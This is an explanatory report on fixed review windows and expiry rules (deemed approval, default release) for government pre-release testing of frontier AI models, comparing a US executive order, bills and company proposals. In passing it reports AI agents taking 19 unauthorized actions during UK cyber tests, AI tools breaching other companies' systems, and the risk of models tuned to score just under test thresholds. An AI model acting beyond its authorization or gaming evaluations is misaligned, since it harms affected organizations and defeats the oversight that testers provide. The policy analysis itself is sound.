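# Fixed review windows and deemed approval for government testing of frontier AI models

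## What a review window is and what silence can mean

A review window is the maximum number of days that a government tester has to examine an AI model before its developer releases it. In the United States, a June 2026 executive order and a bill now before the House of Representatives both use a figure of 30 days. A window also needs an expiry rule for cases where the days run out before the tester has finished the review or reached a decision. The rule could block release until the testers finish, or it could let the developer release the model the next day.

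Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, such as Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Mythos series in 2026. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee contrasts frontier AI, which can serve many purposes, with conventional tools that perform a specific task. This range makes frontier models hard to inspect. Testers cannot work through a list of intended uses, so they look for a few capabilities that could do serious damage. Bills and orders usually apply only to models above a certain size or capability, called covered models.

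### What a pre-release evaluation does

An evaluation for dangerous capabilities measures what harm a model could do if someone misused it or if it acted on its own. Developers give testers access before public release. The American testers work within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's May 2026 release, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed. These versions are useful because a model's refusal to write attack code doesn't show whether it could, and safeguards sometimes fail.

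The testers then set tasks. According to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, the cyber tasks cover finding vulnerabilities, writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a vulnerability) and automating a whole attack. The chemical and biological tasks include predicting and designing biological molecules. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) reports, for example, that British government testers found Anthropic's Mythos could complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network with some reliability, work that would take people 20 hours.

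This testing is hard to rush, particularly when the model acts as an agent, carrying out many steps with software tools and little human prompting. Sayash Kapoor, who studies AI evaluation, gave an example in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Older methods would check whether an agent had booked the right flight, but testers must look at every step to see whether it made a huge mistake on the way. The British testers ran 122 cyber tests over four days in July 2026 and recorded 19 unauthorized actions, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. They identified no real-world harm, but testers still have to look for such actions, and checking only the final answers might miss them.

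Testing produces a report on certain capabilities, measured on certain tasks. The report does not certify that the model is safe, and the AI Security Institute, the British testing body, has called model evaluations "a new and rapidly evolving science".

### Who the testers are and what they may do

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST in the Commerce Department, tests AI models for the US government. It began in 2023 under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*). Its name changed again in the autumn of 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the president directed federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". CAISI remains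 the more familiar name.

CAISI has voluntary agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI that give it access to models before release, and by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out its remit, which covers guidelines, voluntary agreements, unclassified evaluations and coordination with other agencies. The remit doesn't include the power to approve or refuse a release. When CAISI finds a fault, it tells the developer, and any changes the developer then makes are what NIST calls "voluntary product improvements".

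CAISI's British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, dates from November 2023. It is much larger, with £66 million a year and over 100 technical staff by its own count, but it has no more authority over a release than CAISI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, judge it highly effective but note that it cannot compel a company to share a model. The Commons committee says the institute "is not a regulator" and lists the lack of powers to obtain models and to restrict or halt their deployment among the gaps in British law.

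In September 2026 the British institute was to get no access to new models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to reports relayed in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Press reports traced the change to a White House request that both companies keep new models from British testers pending an American review. Access was voluntary, so the institute had no legal means of getting the models back. In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation again. He conceded that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as The Indian Express reported in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

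Neither tester has a veto, but governments have other powers. Earlier in 2026 the US government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. The Frontier Act, a House bill from July, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if there were an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). But Ball and Frazier, two American policy lawyers and analysts, went through the statutes that a president might invoke to impose a general duty to submit models for vetting, and found no good fit. The most promising, the Defense Production Act, lets the government gather information from industry, for instance by inspecting books and records, but they doubt that it lets the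 government force a company to hand over a model. A mandatory window would therefore probably need an act of Congress, and Congress would have to set the rule for what happens when the window expires.

### Four kinds of time limit

"The authority shall complete its review within 30 days" can mean four quite different things, depending on what the law attaches to day 31.

A review window can be a target with no legal consequence if the authority misses it, for example by taking 50 days instead of 30. Pressure to finish on time comes from published statistics, a dissatisfied minister or a difficult hearing.

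A review window can be a duty that a court can enforce. An authority that runs late is then in breach, and the applicant can ask a judge to order it to decide. The judge does not usually grant the permission in the authority's place, so the applicant may win the case and then be refused.

Under deemed approval, the law treats the government's silence when the review window expires as approval. The applicant gets the same permission a signed approval would have given it, even if nobody read the file.

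With deemed refusal, the law treats the same silence as a denial, which gives the applicant a decision to appeal against. Without a decision, an applicant often cannot appeal, so an authority could keep the applicant out of court indefinitely by never deciding.

### Deemed approval and default release

Both deeming rules require an authority that can approve or refuse. The law can treat a licensing office's silence as a license because the office could have issued one. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute have no such power, so their silence cannot count as permission. A statute can instead require the developer to wait a set number of days while such a body tests the model. Under this arrangement, called default release, the developer may go ahead when the period ends, even if the tester has not finished and nobody has approved the release.

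Deemed approval and default release both let the model go out when the window closes, but their legal effects differ afterwards. A deemed approval is a legal act, so the developer can point to it when a customer or a court asks whether the release was lawful. The authority may be able to revoke it, and an outsider who objects may be able to challenge it, though how easily depends on the statute. Under default release, there is no approval to cite, revoke or challenge. If the testers find something alarming a week later, the government needs a separate power to stop a model already on the market, and without one it can only ask the developer to withdraw it.

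Commentators tend to call any release at expiry "automatic approval", which hides the difference between default release and deemed approval. The American AI Security Act, which Representative Josh Gottheimer introduced in November 2026, shows how easily the two can be confused. It would give the review to the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, deployment would generally depend on carrying out the NSA's recommendations, which resembles a power to set conditions. But if the government did not complete the process in time, the bill would simply permit deployment, which is closer to default release than to deemed approval.

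### Day 31

Suppose the developer of an invented model, Kestrel, hands over the complete submission on March 1. A complete submission is all the documents and access that the rule requires before the window starts. The 30-day window ends on March 30, but proper testing needs 40 days, until April 9. By March 30 the testers have finished the cyber work, found nothing of concern, and still need ten more days for the biological work. On April 7, the biological tests would show that Kestrel gives substantial help towards a weapon. Unless the rule provides otherwise, the developer may not release Kestrel before the review ends.

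If the 30 days are only a target, March 31 is an ordinary working day. The testers carry on, the developer waits, and the finding arrives while Kestrel is still in the laboratory. The developer has lost ten days. It could have lost a hundred in the same way, because nothing in the rule tells the two apart. (In a wholly voluntary scheme the position is reversed. The developer may release on March 31, just as it might have done on March 2, and only its own promise and its reputation hold it back.)

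Under an enforceable duty, the tester is in breach from March 31, though Kestrel remains unreleased. The developer can go to court, but few courts would hear the case and rule before April 9, when the review ends. For a short overrun, this rule therefore works much like a target. It starts to have a practical effect when a review drags on for months.

To illustrate deemed approval, the example needs a licensing authority that waits for the testers' report. On March 31 the developer is deemed to hold a license and launches. On April 7 the authority learns of the biological finding. If the statute allows it, the authority then has to withdraw a license it never decided to grant, for a product people have used for a week. If Kestrel is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters, withdrawing the license achieves very little. The Commons committee describes such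 models as difficult to control once released.

If the same authority operates under a rule of deemed refusal, the developer receives a denial without reasons on March 31. It may appeal at once, but the appeal body would receive a test file without the biological part, so a sensible developer would probably wait the ten days instead. The finding then arrives before release, as it did under the target. If the tests had found no problem, the developer would have lost ten days and some legal fees for nothing.

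The remaining case is default release, where no authority licenses the model. Kestrel goes on sale on March 31. The testers can keep working if they still have access (CAISI's current agreements do provide for assessment after deployment), and on April 7 they report their result to the developer. The developer may pull the model, add safeguards or dispute the result, but the testers cannot compel it to act.

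### Delay on one side, an untested model on the other

In every version, the tester needed the same ten extra days. The rule for what happens when the window expires determined who bore the consequences of that delay, and this leads to two complaints.

Developers fear a review that never ends. After a refusal, a company can repair the fault or contest the reasoning, but an unfinished review gives it nothing to repair and possibly nothing to contest, while its competitors carry on. The fear has some basis. NDTV Profit describes the September instruction to OpenAI and Anthropic as one to withhold their models until US authorities deemed them secure, with no time limit. Ball and Frazier argue that laboratories should prefer "a specific, time-bound testing window", perhaps two or three weeks before general release, both to a mandatory regime and to being blamed for an incident they could have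 flagged. They addressed this argument to the laboratories before the June order, and it is not evidence of what the laboratories would accept, but it explains why a company might welcome a deadline that binds the government.

Critics of release at expiry fear that models will go untested when the tester is busy. A window can run out because the model is unusually difficult to test, or because three others arrived in the same month and two evaluators resigned. The model is released in either case, even though the second cause has nothing to do with how dangerous the model is. The Associated Press found that the American government's capacity to check AI systems independently had not kept pace with what the systems can do, and that the center responsible had $10 million a year and no permanent leader.

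Gottheimer's bill is meant to address both complaints. It makes the review compulsory, limits it to 30 days with one 30-day extension (New Jersey 101.5, *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*), and then lets the developer proceed. Gottheimer also says that private testing organizations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. If he is right, nobody outside government could finish a review that the NSA had not completed by day 60.

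## The voluntary 30-day window in the United States

The 30-day window comes from Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The order is mainly about computer security. Anthropic had said that its Mythos model could exploit software vulnerabilities at an unprecedented pace, and the administration wanted government departments, banks and utilities to strengthen their systems. Section 3 gave a group of agencies 60 days to build a classified test of AI models' hacking ability and to design a voluntary framework for early government access to models.

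### Which models the order covers

A model becomes a "covered frontier model" when its cyber capabilities pass a threshold. The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). A model that could help someone build a biological weapon but fell below the cyber threshold would be outside the order, although CAISI could still test it under its own agreements. The order doesn't name CAISI, and it gives CAISI's parent, NIST, only a consulting role.

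Because the test is classified, a developer has to ask the government whether its model qualifies. The framework is supposed to let developers ask while a model is still under development, and agencies may share their assessments "as appropriate". The order sets no deadline for an answer.

The developer of a covered model can then give the government access for "up to 30 days before they plan to release" it to "other trusted partners". The government helps choose these partners, which are organizations that get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure. News reports often shorten this to 30 days before release, as CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* does, but the order counts back from release to the first partner, which can come well before public release. In May, for example, Anthropic's Mythos was available only to a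 small consortium of companies, so a window counted back from public release would have had no date to count from.

Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that it does not authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models (preclearance means official permission before release). The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), repeats the disclaimer but doesn't mention the 30-day window.

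The disclaimer stops agencies from citing Section 3 as their authority to require a license. It doesn't affect the powers they already have under statute, which Section 5 expressly preserves, so an agency could still require a license if a statute allowed it. The law firm Skadden wrote in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) that the framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight.

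### From 90 days to 30

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version on May 21. *White House postpones executive order on AI* (Gold and Holmes, 2026) reports that one draft gave the government up to 90 days before launch, while some companies preferred a shorter period, such as 14 days. The New York Times instead reported that developers would have handed over models between 14 and 90 days before public release, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026).

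The accounts may describe different drafts. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), which compares the May draft with the signed order, fits the first account better. It gives 90 days as the draft's limit and 14 as the figure some industry officials wanted. BGR is a lobbying firm, so its opinion of the order deserves some caution, but it has little reason to misreport a number. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early, unsigned draft would have made the review mandatory.

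Trump called off the May signing a few hours beforehand. He told reporters that the order "could've been a blocker". *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI* (Binkley, 2026) reports that he also said he didn't want to get in the way of the American lead over China. According to a Washington Post account relayed in Engadget's *Trump postpones AI oversight executive order*, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, had pressed him at the last minute, arguing that the system could slow AI development even though participation was voluntary. White House officials were surprised because Sacks had earlier said he could live with the order.

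Twelve days later Trump signed the version with the 30-day window. BGR found only one other notable change, which routed NIST's part in the consultations through the commerce secretary. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at the firm and a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the shorter window "a minor win for the tech industry". He thought the industry's other complaints still applied, including its fear that a voluntary system would later become mandatory.

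The reported objections to 90 days were about speed and competition with China. On the other side, CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* cites a former federal official who had seen the May draft and said the administration wanted more thorough testing than before. The official recalled that earlier evaluations had involved "a lot of hand holding" by the companies, and said the government now felt ready to test models itself. Agencies that do more of the work themselves would presumably need more time, so the cut to 30 days seems to conflict with that aim. Neither side's reported argument was based on how long a cyber evaluation takes, and 30 days looks like a compromise between 14 and 90.

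### What the order leaves open

Most review windows run forward from the day an applicant files, though merger rules often start the count only once the filing is complete. The order instead counts backward from a date the developer chooses. Suppose Kestrel's developer plans to give the model to a dozen banks on April 1. Government access could start as early as March 2. If the developer waits until March 20, the testers get 12 days, which still fits the words "up to 30 days". If the developer then moves the bank release to March 25, the testers get five days.

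The order doesn't specify what the developer must provide for the access to count. If testers receive a version that refuses their requests, or lose their connection for a week, the order doesn't extend the window to make up for the lost days. It also doesn't specify whether a new version of Kestrel, delivered halfway through, starts another 30 days.

The order gives nobody the power to extend the period. The testers can still ask for more time and the developer can agree, but the order sets no procedure for these requests and no limit on their number. A developer that doesn't want to be seen refusing the government might therefore wait far longer than 30 days.

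The order also has no expiry rule. It never obliges the developer to wait, so it is not a form of default release. Kestrel's developer could release the model on day 10. If the developer waits the full 30 days and the testers are late, the order gives it no claim against them, because under Section 5 the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States.

The 30-day window can affect a developer's plans whatever the order's legal force. Skadden advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for up to 30 days of government access. A company that allows for this time will expect the government to finish by a set date.

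### The framework and the reviews so far

The agencies' 60 days ended on August 1. On August 3, a White House official said the framework was final. Days earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. The official gave no details of the metrics or how the government would report results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The White House also would not say when companies would start using the framework or who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

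The framework might answer the questions the order leaves open, but as of September the White House had still not released it. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, wrote to ask for its publication. In CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, Tim Harper of the center said the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law. The White House didn't respond to CBS News' requests for comment.

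There is a reasonable case for keeping the test secret, because a developer that knew the tasks could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a list of what the NSA looks for might interest attackers. These reasons don't apply to the procedure. The order classifies the benchmarking process but has no provision for classifying the framework, and the White House could publish the rule on when the 30 days begin without revealing any test questions.

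Outsiders also can't tell how many days a review took or whether any has overrun, because neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or even say that a review took place. CAISI might once have provided some of this information, but it has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Officials there were also recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could lead to altered or muted findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring the center more money.

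Little is known about individual models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through a two-week gated rollout, in which only selected users had access before the wider release. This measures something different from the two-week period that some companies had wanted in May, because the order's 30 days come before the trusted partners receive a model, and a gated rollout begins when the first of them does. The length of the rollout therefore doesn't show how long government testers had GPT-5.6, or whether they had finished testing it.

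Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra, its next flagship model, for review and that the process had been "productive". This is OpenAI's own account of the review, and Altman did not say how many days it took.

### The request that American agencies go first

The Office of the National Cyber Director made the September request to keep new models from British testers, according to a Politico report cited in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. A senior official said the White House wanted to review the models and secure American systems before the companies shared the models with partners abroad. The official called this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

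The AI Security Institute had nevertheless tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, as its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee. Both statements can be true if American agencies got access to Astra first and finished early enough to leave the British some time to test it. British testers got no access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before its launch. Anthropic told the institute that the model was available only to a set of American organizations.

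If American agencies test a model first, they use up time that a second tester might need. If they took the full 30 days and the developer then planned a two-week partner stage, British testers would have at most two weeks before the public release. If the Americans ran late, the British might have no time at all. The order doesn't mention foreign testers, and the reported request set no deadline for the American agencies to finish.

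The administration dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph report relayed by Reuters in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* credits lobbying by Narayan, the AI minister. The request lasted only weeks, but it affected British testers without any new law. An informal White House request can evidently change who tests a model and when, even under a scheme described as voluntary.

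### The export control shutdown

The earlier block on releasing Anthropic's latest models to foreign nationals relied on a much stronger power, an export control order, which restricts who may receive a technology. The order shut the models down for 19 days. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* describes the block as part of a wider crackdown on global access to frontier models.

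The nineteen-day episode was an export block, so it shouldn't be counted as a short review under the 30-day window. The government starts an export block by issuing an order, and the block can last until the government lifts it, with no fixed maximum. The 30-day limit applies only to the access that developers offer under the framework, so Anthropic couldn't have used it to find out when its models would return.

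The government could use the same power after a completed review. Kestrel's developer could give the government its full 30 days, hear of no problem and still face an export block on day 31, because Section 5 of the order preserves agencies' existing legal authority. A statute with default release would work the same way unless Congress specified that release at expiry overrides other controls. Developers should therefore expect less from a deadline, since it limits the tester but not the rest of the government.

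It should also reassure critics of release at expiry, though only a little. An export order might give the government a quick way to act on a finding that arrives after launch. But export law concerns foreign recipients, so it is a poor fit for a model that is dangerous in anyone's hands. Other powers are narrower still. Before the Mythos preview, the Defense Department had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, but the label only barred defense contractors from using the company's technology, and in June Anthropic was still suing to overturn it.

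### The position in December 2026

The 30-day window was still voluntary at the start of December 2026. MeriTalk contrasted it with Gottheimer's bill in mid-November. Over the summer, the administration had considered another approach, a draft order for an industry body that would regulate its own members, but the draft stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

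Since then the White House has moved further toward self-regulation. On September 29 six technology companies signed a one-page accord that commits them to internal controls, audits and third-party evaluations. The law firm Crowell & Moring saw this as a move away from the June order's government scrutiny (*White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*, 2026).

In October Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that coordinates AI policy. On October 9 it said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. But under its reported charter, the Force has yet to examine a legal duty to report them. The Force has 120 days to advise the president on matters including standards for advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. If that period began with the October 4 announcement,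 its advice is due on February 1, 2027.

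## Proposals for a mandatory window and what each says about expiry

Developers can release a model at any time under a voluntary scheme but not under a mandatory one, so a mandatory scheme must specify what happens when the review window expires or leave the question to a court.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) was published on June 2, 2026, the day Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It proposes federal legislation that would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models but let developers release them if CAISI ran out of time. According to Khan's (2026) critical commentary, also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Anthropic followed eight days later with a framework modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in which the government could block or reverse a release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an industry-funded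 standards body in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*.

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would give the NSA access to models before release. Gottheimer's House bill includes a 30-day NSA review. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes an expiry rule for the existing voluntary framework.

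| Proposal | Days | Tester | Power to block | At expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | A fixed period, with no number given | CAISI | None | Developer may release "without penalty" |
| De Mooy's standards | A fixed maximum, with no number of her own | NSA-led group | Only under a defined legal authority | Release, unless the government invokes that authority |
| Gottheimer's American AI Security Act | 30, plus one extension of 30 | NSA | Release generally depends on carrying out the NSA's recommendations | Developer may release |
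| Warner's Secure AI Development Act | At least 21 before release | NSA | None | No rule |
| Hassabis's standards body | Up to 30 | Industry-funded body | None at first, a required pass later | No release without a pass, once passing is compulsory |
| Anthropic's framework and draft bill | Enough for the evaluators | FAA-style regime | Yes, through court orders | Too little time for evaluators is a violation |

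The numbers in the "Days" column aren't all comparable. Gottheimer's 30 days limit how long the tester may take, so a larger number would favor the tester over the developer. Warner's 21 days are the minimum period of access that the developer must give the NSA, not a deadline for the NSA to finish testing.

### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's blueprint would have Congress first give CAISI a permanent legal basis, more money, faster hiring and access to classified computers. The duty to submit models for evaluation would begin only when CAISI had "sufficient technical expertise and operational capacity". The blueprint doesn't specify who would decide that CAISI had met this condition, or what would happen if it later lost the capacity.

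CAISI would then assess a model's capabilities, the effectiveness of its safeguards and the risk of the system as the public would use it. This is a lot to test in a short window, and testers who remove the safeguards to measure capabilities must restore them to test the safeguards themselves. CAISI would recommend changes but could not approve or refuse the release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, then publish the findings and explain how it had responded.

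The one-sentence expiry rule lets the developer deploy without penalty if CAISI does not finish within the statutory period "due to bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints". The three named causes all sound like shortages at CAISI, but "other constraints" could be read much more widely. If Kestrel's developer gave CAISI a connection that failed for the first week, the developer could argue that the failure counted as a constraint, and CAISI would answer that a company shouldn't benefit from a delay it caused. A statute would need to settle this, most simply by pausing the review period while the access is broken.

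"Without penalty" probably means that a developer wouldn't be punished for releasing an unevaluated model, but could still face a claim from someone the model harmed. Elsewhere in the blueprint, OpenAI argues that liability law should preserve accountability for severe harms and shouldn't offer "blanket safe harbors".

The blueprint also gives developers a commercial reason to let CAISI finish testing. Its procurement rules would bar federal agencies from using frontier systems on government devices unless the systems had undergone a recognized safety evaluation. If Kestrel went on sale on March 31 with the biological tests outstanding, its developer might be unable to sell it to the government until CAISI or another recognized evaluator had completed the work. That would matter much less to a company that sells mainly to consumers than to one with large federal contracts.

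OpenAI leaves open how partial results should be published. The developer must disclose what CAISI found, but on March 31 CAISI has no findings on Kestrel's biological capabilities because it hasn't finished testing them. A published report could therefore contain only good news about cyber risks. Requiring the developer to state which tests were incomplete would add little work and would prevent a misleading impression.

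### De Mooy's closed list of outcomes

Michelle De Mooy, an AI governance consultant, wrote in August 2026 about the secret framework under the executive order. She accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable, but is concerned that a review without published limits lets the government treat developers as it likes.

She wants a maximum period and "a default to release at expiration". If officials believe that a restriction should continue, they would have to invoke a defined legal authority and state their grounds. Every review would end in one of five ways:

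- the developer may proceed
- the developer may proceed with conditions
- the developer may deploy the model to a limited group
- the government delays the release for a bounded time while it gathers more evidence
- the government restricts the model under an identified legal authority

Each outcome would require a written rationale tied to published standards, and the developer could appeal to another government authority.

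The bounded delay makes De Mooy's rule quite different from OpenAI's. Suppose Kestrel's testers asked on March 30 for ten more days because the biological work was incomplete. Under De Mooy's rule, the government could order that delay if it had the legal power. Under OpenAI's, CAISI could only recommend it, and the developer could decline. De Mooy's default applies when the government makes no decision by the deadline, whereas OpenAI's applies whenever the evaluation is unfinished.

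De Mooy does not say how many bounded delays the government may order in a row. Three 30-day delays would produce the long review she wants to prevent, though the government would have to give written reasons for each. She also proposes annual public statistics on how long reviews take, which would at least reveal repeated delays.

The "defined legal authority" in De Mooy's rule is a harder problem, because the voluntary framework creates no new power to hold a model back and export controls fit the purpose badly. A new statute could supply that power, but the FRONTIER Act's suspension power, for example, requires an "imminent catastrophic risk", which a half-finished test will rarely prove. Officials with worrying early results might have good reason to want ten more days and still be unable to meet that standard. De Mooy's rule would work better with a lower legal standard for a short delay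 and a higher one for a lasting restriction.

### Access periods in the Senate bills

Warner's bill would require a provider to give the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center access to a frontier model at least 21 calendar days before introducing it into interstate or foreign commerce. The access must include the model's weights, its configuration files and the software needed to run it, so the NSA could run the model on its own computers and wouldn't lose testing days when the developer's service failed. *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*, by the law firm King & Spalding, contrasts this compulsory access with the voluntary order.

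The bill's starting point is less clear. The heading refers to testing before "public release", but the duty counts back from the model's introduction into commerce. Giving Kestrel to a dozen paying banks might count as introducing it into commerce, weeks before the public could use it. The 21 days would then have to come before the banks received the model.

A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board within NIST would determine which capabilities are dangerous enough for a model to be covered. The Commerce Department would have 90 days to set up the board, which would first meet within 120 days of the bill becoming law. The access duty does not depend on the board finishing this work, so developers might at first have to judge for themselves whether a model was covered.

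After testing, the NSA would share "relevant guidance" to inform "voluntary vendor actions". The bill sets no deadline for the guidance and gives the NSA no power to refuse a release. If Kestrel's developer hands over the model on March 1, the developer appears free to release it on March 22, even if testing is unfinished. The bill therefore allows release by default, although it never states this as a rule.

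The penalty clause complicates this. A provider that violates the access rule must pay at least $100,000 for each day on which its model is available without the NSA's voluntary guidance. The clause allows two readings:

- **The fine punishes late access.** A developer that gave the full 21 days has committed no violation and owes nothing, even if the guidance never arrives. A developer that gave only 15 days pays until it has the guidance, so a slow NSA makes its fine larger.
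- **The fine punishes release without guidance.** Every developer then has to wait for the NSA, and the 21 days offer no protection at all.

The late-access reading fits the text better, because the clause begins with a violation of the access rule. It would also be odd to call guidance "voluntary" if a company had to obtain it to avoid a fine. But a drafter who wanted only to punish late access would not have needed to mention guidance.

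Before suing, the attorney general would also have to give the provider seven days to correct its mistake by withdrawing the model from commerce and handing it to the NSA. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

A later Senate bill, which would create an AI Safety Board, provides for access 45 days before release. That would be long enough for Kestrel's 40-day test, while 21 days would cover just over half of it. A longer window makes an overrun less likely in an ordinary case, but the legislation still needs an expiry rule for when a model is hard to test or several are submitted in the same month.

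A Republican objection blocked the bill in September, but Warner promised to keep pushing it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). In a Reuters interview that appeared in The Straits Times' *'I'm not a doomer'*, he said he wanted action before release because he thought a rival bipartisan bill, though well intentioned, focused too much on reporting incidents after they happened.

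### Hassabis, Anthropic and tests a model must pass

Hassabis models his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded private body that regulates Wall Street firms under government supervision. Developers would at first share models voluntarily for up to 30 days before release. The new body would test them for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities and for deception. Once its methods had proved reliable, all frontier models, including foreign and open-weight ones, would have to pass before anyone could deploy them in the United States.

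If the test is late, Kestrel's developer can still release on March 31 in the voluntary stage and accept the criticism, but in the compulsory stage it must wait because it has no pass. Axios' account gives 30 days for the voluntary stage only. If the body kept that limit in the compulsory stage without an expiry rule, the 30 days would only be a target, and the developer would have neither a pass nor a refusal to contest.

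Industry funding might make such overruns less common. A body that can charge developers could hire more testers when submissions rise, while CAISI depends on money from Congress. But an industry-funded body would depend on the companies whose models it tests. Hassabis proposes to address this with a board that has a majority of independent members, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

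Anthropic's framework would let the government block or reverse the deployment of models that fail their tests. Its draft bill relies on court orders to do this and treats giving evaluators too little time as a violation, so a developer that rushed its evaluators couldn't use the incomplete tests as a reason to release. OpenAI's rule does nearly the opposite, allowing the developer to go ahead because the tests are incomplete.

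But "too little time" is harder to plan around than a fixed date. A company can schedule a release around a 30-day deadline, but it may learn only in court whether 35 days were enough to test a new kind of agent. The court would also need evidence to justify an order, and an unfinished test might provide very little. The advantage is that a judge with no stake in the launch or the testing agency's reputation would hear both sides before permanently blocking a release.

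### Bills that rely on reports, audits or participation

Most of the legislation with bipartisan support takes a different approach. *The Great American AI Act* (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, 2026) is a discussion draft that Obernolte, a California Republican, released in June with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Developers would publish safety reports before deploying new frontier models, and organizations licensed by CAISI would audit them, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Each violation could cost $1 million.

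The 269-page draft was then split into 11 bills, because a single bill might have gone to as many as eight House committees. The safety provisions became the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). A summary by Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) describes an annual independent audit and a transparency report that a developer must publish "before or when" it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The developer can publish that report on launch day without waiting for a government tester to read it, so the reporting duty has no review window that could expire.

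The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, looks much stricter. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a summary of the bill, describes a testing program in the Energy Department for systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Nobody could deploy such a system unless its developer complied with the program's participation rules, and violators would be fined $1 million a day. The bill gives the department 90 days to launch the program but doesn't limit how long the department may take to test a model.

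The bill makes release conditional on participation, so when a developer can release a model depends on what participation involves. If it means enrolling and handing over what the department requests, the developer could release the model before the tests were complete. If it means staying until the department finishes, a slow test would keep the model off the market indefinitely. De Mooy also points out that computing power can be measured before training, but that later fine-tuning can change what a model can do without crossing the 10^26 threshold.

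A Senate draft reported in September would have gone further than the House bills. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and allow the government to block unsafe models. By the end of the month the Senate's bipartisan talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bill before the election.

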